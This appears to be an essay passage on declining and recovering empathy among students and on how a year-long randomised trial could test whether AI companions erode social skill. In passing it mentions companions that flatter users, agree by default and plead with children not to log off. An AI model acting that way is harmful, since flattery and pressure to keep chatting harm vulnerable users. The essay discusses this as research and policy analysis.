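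Even a clear cohort effect would not identify its cause, because childhood changed in many ways at once. Scientific American suggests gentler parenting and lessons in social and emotional skills. Both are reasonable guesses, but its figures show the lessons spreading mostly after the empathy data end. The share of US principals who reported using a curriculum for these skills rose from 46% in 2017–18 to 83% in 2023–24. According to the press release, the researchers ruled out economic causes such as unemployment, but that claim seems too strong for a comparison of yearly averages.

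Data from China make it even harder to attribute these changes to a single cause. Liu and Xin (2025), in *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization*, pooled 89 studies of 48,400 students and found that self-rated empathy fell between 2009 and 2019, while it was rising in the United States, even though smartphones were spreading in both countries. Liu and Xin link the fall to the growth of markets, but anything else that grew steadily in China that decade would fit about as well. They also cite a smaller analysis of 4,082 Chinese students that found empathy rose between 2009 and 2015.

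### What the recovery counts against

The American recovery is good evidence against the simple prediction that self-rated empathy would keep falling as young people spent more time on their phones. Phones and social media also don't fit the timing of the earlier fall. It was steepest in samples from after 2000, but Facebook opened to the general public only in 2006 and the first iPhone went on sale in 2007, about when empathy reached its low point. Konrath, O'Brien and Hsing had suggested social media as one possible cause of the fall, and the later rise is evidence against that explanation.

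But the recovery doesn't show that phones were harmless. If they lowered empathy by 0.2 SD while changes in parenting raised it by 0.6 SD, the average would still have risen by 0.4 SD. Phones could also have harmed a minority of students while the average rose. And since self-ratings barely predict performance, students could have come to value empathy more while getting worse at comforting a friend.

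### The baseline for AI

These studies also provide a record of empathy and social skill before ChatGPT, which researchers could compare with later scores.

| Study | People | Years covered | Who did the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konrath and colleagues | US college students and high school seniors | 1979–2018 | Students themselves |
| Downey and Gibbs | US children up to fifth grade | 1998–2004 and 2010–2016 | Teachers and parents |
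| Frye and colleagues | US pupils from kindergarten to twelfth grade | 1988 and 2007 | Parents, teachers and pupils |
| Liu and Xin | Chinese college students | 2009–2019 | Students themselves |

All four series end before the pandemic. They rely on ratings, so they provide no baseline for how well people perform on a test or in a filmed disagreement. *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?* (Vitaglione and Van Allen, 2024), a conference poster, offers a more recent but much smaller comparison, in which scores on a measure of cognitive empathy had continued to fall while scores on a measure of affective empathy had recovered. The cognitive empathy result conflicts with the larger update, but with only 178 students, chance alone could move an average by about 0.15 SD in either direction.

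A national average would also be a poor way to detect harm from AI companions. By Common Sense Media's figures, about 4% of American children discuss their feelings or personal problems with AI every day. If all of them lost 0.5 SD of social skill, the average for all children would fall by 0.02 SD. Empathic concern fell by about that much in an average year between 1979 and 2009, before ChatGPT existed, so only a much more widespread effect would stand out.

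Even a large fall since 2018 would be hard to attribute to AI, because the pandemic happened in the same period. A child who missed kindergarten in 2020 turned about eleven in 2026, an age at which many children are trying chatbots, so poor social skills at that age could come from missed school or from chatbots. Comparing these children with younger ones could help separate the two causes. If school closures caused the fall, children who started school after reopening should have better social skills at the same age. If AI caused it, they should do no better, and possibly worse, because they will have had chatbots from an earlier age.

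## What study could establish an effect

National averages cannot show whether heavy AI conversation erodes social skill, because few of the people they cover are heavy users. The trials so far lasted only weeks and mostly measured feelings. De Freitas also criticizes the lack of a group without AI in the strongest studies suggesting that AI companions replace human company, a four-week trial and a year-long panel. A better study would follow heavy users for about a year, decide at random who keeps their companion, and test how well they deal with people.

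### Three groups for a year

The main trial should recruit adults who already talk to an AI companion every day, or who have just signed up for one and seem likely to. Only 4% of the 2,028 UK adults Kirk and colleagues questioned said they used AI for company or emotional support daily. Finding 2,400 daily users by random survey would mean questioning about 60,000 people, so it would be easier to recruit through the companion apps.

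| Group | What its members do for a year |
|---|---|
| Companion | Keep using their companion as much as they like |
| Task | Give up the companion and use an assistant that helps with work but declines personal conversation |
| Contact | Use the same assistant, and get help with seeing people, such as club fees and a weekly meeting with another participant |

The main comparison is between the companion and task groups. People in the task group can fill their free evenings with friends, television or TikTok, so the comparison shows whether companion use leaves people worse off than whatever they would otherwise do.

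The contact group shows what deliberate practice with people adds. Its weekly meetings build on the trial at UBC, where texting a fellow student eased loneliness. The group also checks whether the tests are sensitive enough. If a year of meetings didn't raise anyone's score, the tests would probably be too crude to detect lost practice either, and finding no difference between the other two groups would mean little.

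One weakness is that the task group still uses AI, so the trial would test only personal conversation and could miss harm that every kind of AI use does. Task use may also matter. According to Arizona State University, teenagers told Ha's team that they used AI for homework help instead of asking classmates, and Zhao and colleagues found less loneliness when people gave up assistants they mostly used for work. Adding a fourth group that used no AI would let the trial detect such harm, but I doubt many people would stick to that for a year.

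### What researchers can ask of minors

This design doesn't require anyone to start using a companion heavily, because the companion group continues its existing use. That matters most for minors. The MIT and OpenAI trial excluded under-18s, and AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* points out that they are still learning basic social skills. They need their own results, but researchers should not assign them to talk to a chatbot for an hour a day to test whether they get worse at keeping friends.

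Researchers assign minors to use AI when they expect it to help. FindATrial's *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism* describes a Stanford trial of short daily conversation practice, with a planned 540 participants aged 11 to 35. In a UC Irvine trial, researchers ask parents and children aged 12 and over to use a chatbot when they argue. These trials could show that AI helps with a particular task, but they would provide little evidence about the effects of years of everyday use.

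Taking a companion away can be harmful too. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Researchers should therefore screen people for suicidal thoughts, reduce use gradually, provide a counsellor and let anyone go back to their companion. Because of the screening, the results would not apply to some of the most vulnerable users.

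### Encouraging people to cut down

A gentler option for teenagers who already use AI companions is an encouragement design, in which researchers encourage a randomly chosen half to use the companions less. They might offer that half a small weekly payment, or an app that closes the companion after 15 minutes, and anyone could ignore the offer.

The analysis must compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who did not, including those who ignored it. Teenagers who choose to cut down may be more sociable to begin with, so comparing them with the rest would bring back the old problem of confounding. Suppose the encouraged group ends up 0.04 SD ahead, and the offer led 40% of its members to cut down. If it did nothing for the other 60%, the effect on those who cut down was

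0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1 SD

This design works only if the encouragement affects social skill solely by changing companion use. A weekly message suggesting that participants call a friend instead would violate this condition, because it might prompt some to call without cutting down on companion use. The messages should mention only the companion, and the comparison group should earn the same amount for an unrelated task, such as filling in a diary.

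Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that such estimates are also limited to the people whose behaviour the encouragement changes. The teenagers whose parents worry about them are the ones most devoted to their AI companions, and they will probably ignore a small payment.

A trial that runs in the opposite direction is already publicly registered. In *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) plan to nudge randomly chosen members of an online panel to have daily personal conversations with AI. The outcomes include loneliness, well-being and real-life interactions, so the trial may help to measure how much AI conversation displaces human contact, but the registered summary lists no test of social skill.

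### Testing people with strangers

Participants should take the same tests before the trial and at the end of the year. Most of the testing could happen in one session with a hired stranger who doesn't know which group the participant is in.

The stranger talks about a real problem for ten minutes, then says how well the participant understood it. Researchers use the recording of that talk for an empathic accuracy task. Next, the two have 15 minutes to agree on which charity will receive $50, and the stranger is told to argue for a charity the participant didn't choose. Coders who don't know which group each participant was in score both conversations for behaviors such as interrupting, showing contempt, giving ground and reconciling.

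Two friends or relatives should also report on the participant's behaviour. They will often know whether the participant has given up an AI companion, which could bias their answers, so researchers should ask about particular events, such as whether the participant apologised after their last quarrel. Loneliness should be a secondary outcome.

If each session takes 40 minutes, testing 2,400 people three times, including a later follow-up, would take 4,800 hours of the strangers' time, plus the time needed to code the recordings.

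I would make the average of the three blind-scored tests the main outcome, because researchers with several scores could be tempted to report whichever looks worst. However, companions might damage only one ability, and the average would then understate the loss. If the three scores correlate at 0.3, a loss of 0.2 SD in handling disagreement alone would lower the average by about 0.09 of its own SD. The researchers should therefore also report each score separately, with a stricter threshold for significance.

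### How many people it would take

The power formula used for the shorter trials also gives the number needed here. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD, each group needs

2 × (2.8 / 0.1)² ≈ 1,570 people

In the encouragement design, the average effect falls to 0.04 SD, and the number of people needed rises to about 9,800. Halving an effect quadruples the number needed, so a study needs far more people if most of them ignore the offer.

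A trial needs fewer people if it adjusts for each person's score on a first test, as some of the shorter trials did. If that score correlates at 0.7 with the final one, the adjustment leaves only 51% of the variation in final scores (1 − 0.7²), so the trial needs about half as many people.

| Situation | Average effect | Per group, final test only | Per group, with a first test |
|---|---|---|---|
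| Everyone does as asked | 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 800 |
| A quarter of the companion group loses interest | 0.075 SD | 2,790 | 1,420 |
| Encouragement changes use in 60% | 0.06 SD | 4,360 | 2,220 |
| Encouragement changes use in 40% | 0.04 SD | 9,800 | 5,000 |

The second row is quite realistic, since 108 of the 439 Character.AI users who answered the second survey by Zhang and colleagues had stopped using chatbots without anyone asking them to. The last two rows show that persuading more people to cut down can reduce the required sample by more than half, so improving the encouragement may be a better use of money than recruiting more participants.

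A correlation of 0.7 may also be too high for coded conversations, because how well someone talks to a stranger depends partly on the stranger. If it were 0.4, the required sample would rise from 800 to about 1,320. Averaging the three tests should reduce the number needed.

These numbers count only the people who finish the study. If 37% returned, as in the Character.AI panel, researchers would have to start with about 2,160 people per group to end with 800. Kirk's trial kept 89% of its participants, but it lasted four weeks, and this study would last a year.

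Researchers who want separate answers for adolescents and isolated adults need a full-sized trial for each group. They should define isolation beforehand, perhaps as seeing a friend or relative less than once a week. There is reason to expect less harm among isolated adults, since an AI companion may replace little human contact. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the main effects of an agreeable AI did not depend on the strength of people's social networks, but none of those outcomes was a test of social skill.

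Paying participants would also be expensive. Zhao and colleagues recruited people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. At that rate, a year without companions would cost $2,080 a person, or about $3.3 million for 1,600 people in the task and contact groups. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) reports that OpenAI has offered $5 million in grants for research on AI and teenagers' development, up to $1 million per award. OpenAI says it will judge proposals partly on their independence, but a public or charitable funder would be better placed to pay for a trial that might embarrass the company.

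### Logged use and less agreeable companions

Researchers should record chatbot use from logs instead of asking participants to remember it. Mansfield and colleagues note that privacy laws in places such as the UK and California give people a right to a copy of their own data, which they can donate. The logs should cover other chatbots too, in case anyone in the task group has switched to one. Researchers should use the logs to measure how well participants kept to the plan, but should not exclude those who broke it, because the groups would then no longer be random.

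The trial should also vary how much the companion agrees with its user. Half of the companion group could keep the ordinary version, while the other half get one that asks how the other person in a quarrel might see it. With 400 people in each half and a baseline test, researchers could detect a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations. This design doesn't require giving anyone, least of all a minor, a more flattering companion than the one they already have.

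Making a chatbot less agreeable takes some work. Ibrahim and colleagues had to add a second step to remove leftover praise from the neutral AI's replies, because the model tended to agree even without instructions to do so. Kirk and colleagues instead changed the model's internal activity, partly because users find this harder to override by asking for a different manner. They found that moderately warm versions were more appealing than very warm ones and created more attachment. If agreement works the same way, comparing only two versions could be misleading, so a larger trial should include at least three.

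Companies may also change their models during the year. The researchers could run their own companion on a downloadable model, as Kirk did, and keep it fixed. But a Replika user with a companion of two years may not want a substitute, so it would be better if the company agreed to keep the old version running.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that research on specific design choices is more useful than a verdict on a whole technology, because nobody can realistically remove social media from an entire population. The same seems true of AI companions, since a company can, within a month, make its chatbot argue more with users.

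### After the year ends

At the end of the year, the researchers should ask a random half of the companion group to stop for three months, then test everyone again. If the people who stopped have caught up with the task group by then, they had probably neglected their skills without losing them.

This follow-up can't replace the main trial, just as a study in which people quit Facebook for a few weeks can't measure harm done over years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare such studies to asking long-term users of Duolingo, the language app, to stop for a week, then concluding from their unchanged fluency that they had learned nothing from it.

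Participants should stop talking to the AI gradually. In Kirk's trial, people's sadness about ending conversations rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access.

### Randomising whole classes

A trial that randomises individuals does not measure what happens when a whole group of friends changes its habits. Bak-Coleman and colleagues wrote that measuring this would require randomising people together with their friends and family, and that they knew of no social media trial that had done so.

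Amy Orben, one of the paper's authors, is now helping to lead a trial that comes closer. ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026) describes a plan to randomise 30 to 36 whole year groups at schools in Bradford, with 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. An app will limit half of the year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it overnight. For the other half, the app will only record their use. The trial lasts six weeks and its main outcome is anxiety, so it won't show much about social skill. The same method would suit a study of AI companions well if the study ran for a school year.

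Randomising classes takes more pupils, because classmates share teachers and friends and so tend to resemble each other. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (pupils per class − 1) × similarity

where similarity is the share of variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils per class and a similarity of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.2. The 800 people per group become 1,760, or about 70 classes. By contrast, Chen, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Guiding Adolescents’ Appropriate Use of AI for Emotional Support*, register a Hong Kong trial with 500 students but only four classes. If they assign whole classes, one unusually good teacher could easily look like an effect of AI. Their outcomes are feelings and school results.

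Researchers could separate group effects from individual ones by encouraging all pupils to talk less with AI in some classes, a random half in others, and none in the rest. If the social skills of unencouraged pupils improved more in the half-encouraged classes than in the classes where nobody was encouraged, the likely reason would be that their classmates had changed.

Most pupils in an ordinary class don't use AI companions heavily, so a class trial could detect a large effect that spreads among friends but would easily miss a modest effect on a few users.

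### Choosing the smallest effect that matters

A trial can't show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that any harm is smaller than a limit the researchers chose before seeing the results. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, describes several ways to choose that limit. One is to ask people whether their mood has changed "a little" and measure how far the scores of those who say yes have moved. In the chapter's example, they moved about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

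For social skill, the researchers could ask friends whether a participant has become a little harder to get on with, then measure the average fall in test scores among participants whose friends say yes. I suspect this would give a limit well above 0.1 SD, because raters in Kumar's coaching experiment could not tell apart conversations whose scores differed by about a quarter of an SD.

I would still use 0.1 SD for the average, because it could mean a loss of 0.5 SD in one user in five, which friends might well notice. Someone who cares only about changes that most users' friends would notice could reasonably choose 0.2 SD, which would need only about 200 people per group. Everyone should choose before seeing the results, because afterwards a critic of AI could always say that the remaining possible harm matters, and a company could always say that it doesn't.

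The researchers should publish the limit with the rest of their plan, including the main comparison, the scoring rules, the treatment of dropouts and any subgroup definitions. Sewall and Parry also want researchers to turn their verbal theories into precise causal models. Here, for example, they would state that AI companions reduce time with friends and that this reduces social skill. A specification curve could cover any choices that remain open.

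Researchers can have good reasons to change a study plan. Ibrahim and colleagues registered all five of their main studies and listed their departures from the plan, so readers can judge those changes.

### Which results would count

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects beyond the chosen limits in either direction. The important limit for erosion is −0.1 SD. If the whole confidence interval lies above it, the trial has ruled out meaningful harm, even if a smaller loss remains possible.

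With 800 people per group and a good first test, the 95% interval would extend about 0.07 SD on either side of the estimate. These are some possible results for the main comparison:

| Companion group minus task group | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 SD | −0.27 to −0.13 | Erosion large enough to matter |
| −0.09 SD | −0.16 to −0.02 | Erosion, though perhaps too small to matter |
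| −0.05 SD | −0.12 to 0.02 | Undecided |
| −0.02 SD | −0.09 to 0.05 | Neither meaningful harm nor meaningful benefit |
| 0.10 SD | 0.03 to 0.17 | Benefit, though perhaps too small to matter |

If AI companions had no effect, this trial would have about an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.1 SD. (Equivalence tests usually use a 90% interval, which would raise the chance to 88%.) But if the true loss were 0.05 SD, the trial would find erosion about 29% of the time, rule out a loss of 0.1 SD another 29%, and be inconclusive the other 42%. Only a much larger trial could give a reliable answer for an effect that close to 0.1 SD.

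The other measures would help to explain the result. If friends reported fewer apologies but the companion group did as well as before with strangers, people would probably still have the skill but be using it less. If the contact group improved and the other two groups didn't differ, human company would be good practice, but using a companion would be no worse than whatever people did instead. If the ordinary companion did harm and the less agreeable one did not, the remedy would be to make the chatbot less agreeable. A change in loneliness alone would not count as erosion of social skill.

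### Should policy wait?

A study with a year of companion use, plus recruitment, follow-up and coding, would take perhaps three years. A twelve-year-old who gets a companion today would be fifteen by the time it finished, too late for the results to change how they spent those years.

The best argument for acting early comes from Haidt and Rausch, who argue in After Babel that society let social media companies experiment on children, and that the results are now very hard to undo. They don't want the same to happen with AI companions. Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University add that technology companies benefit from slow science because they can cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to regulate them. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and Matias propose a standard of "minimum viable evidence", under which researchers would start testing safer designs before proving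 harm. Panels of experts or the public could set the standard, and would require less evidence when a company obstructed research.

The World Happiness Report (2026) warns that rules based on overstated evidence can fail or do harm. Mansfield and colleagues give the example of South Korea, which barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. from 2011 to 2021, although research suggested that the law had no effect. A ban on AI companions might also deprive a shy teenager of a place to rehearse conversation, and age checks raise privacy problems for everyone.

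I don't think policymakers should wait for the trial, but how much evidence they need for a policy should depend on how much harm it would do if they were wrong. Stopping an AI companion from pleading with a child who wants to log off would do the child almost no harm, so a modest chance that the pleading is harmful is reason enough. Banning companions for all under-18s would harm some of them considerably. The evidence that companions erode social skills is too weak to justify a ban by itself, though lawmakers may have other reasons for one, such as sexual content or bad responses to suicidal users.

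Governments could also produce evidence by introducing rules in some areas before others. If a regulator wanted AI companions to be less flattering to under-18s, it could require the change in a randomly chosen half of school catchment areas a year before the rest. Teachers could rate pupils' social skills before and after the change, on forms that many schools already use.
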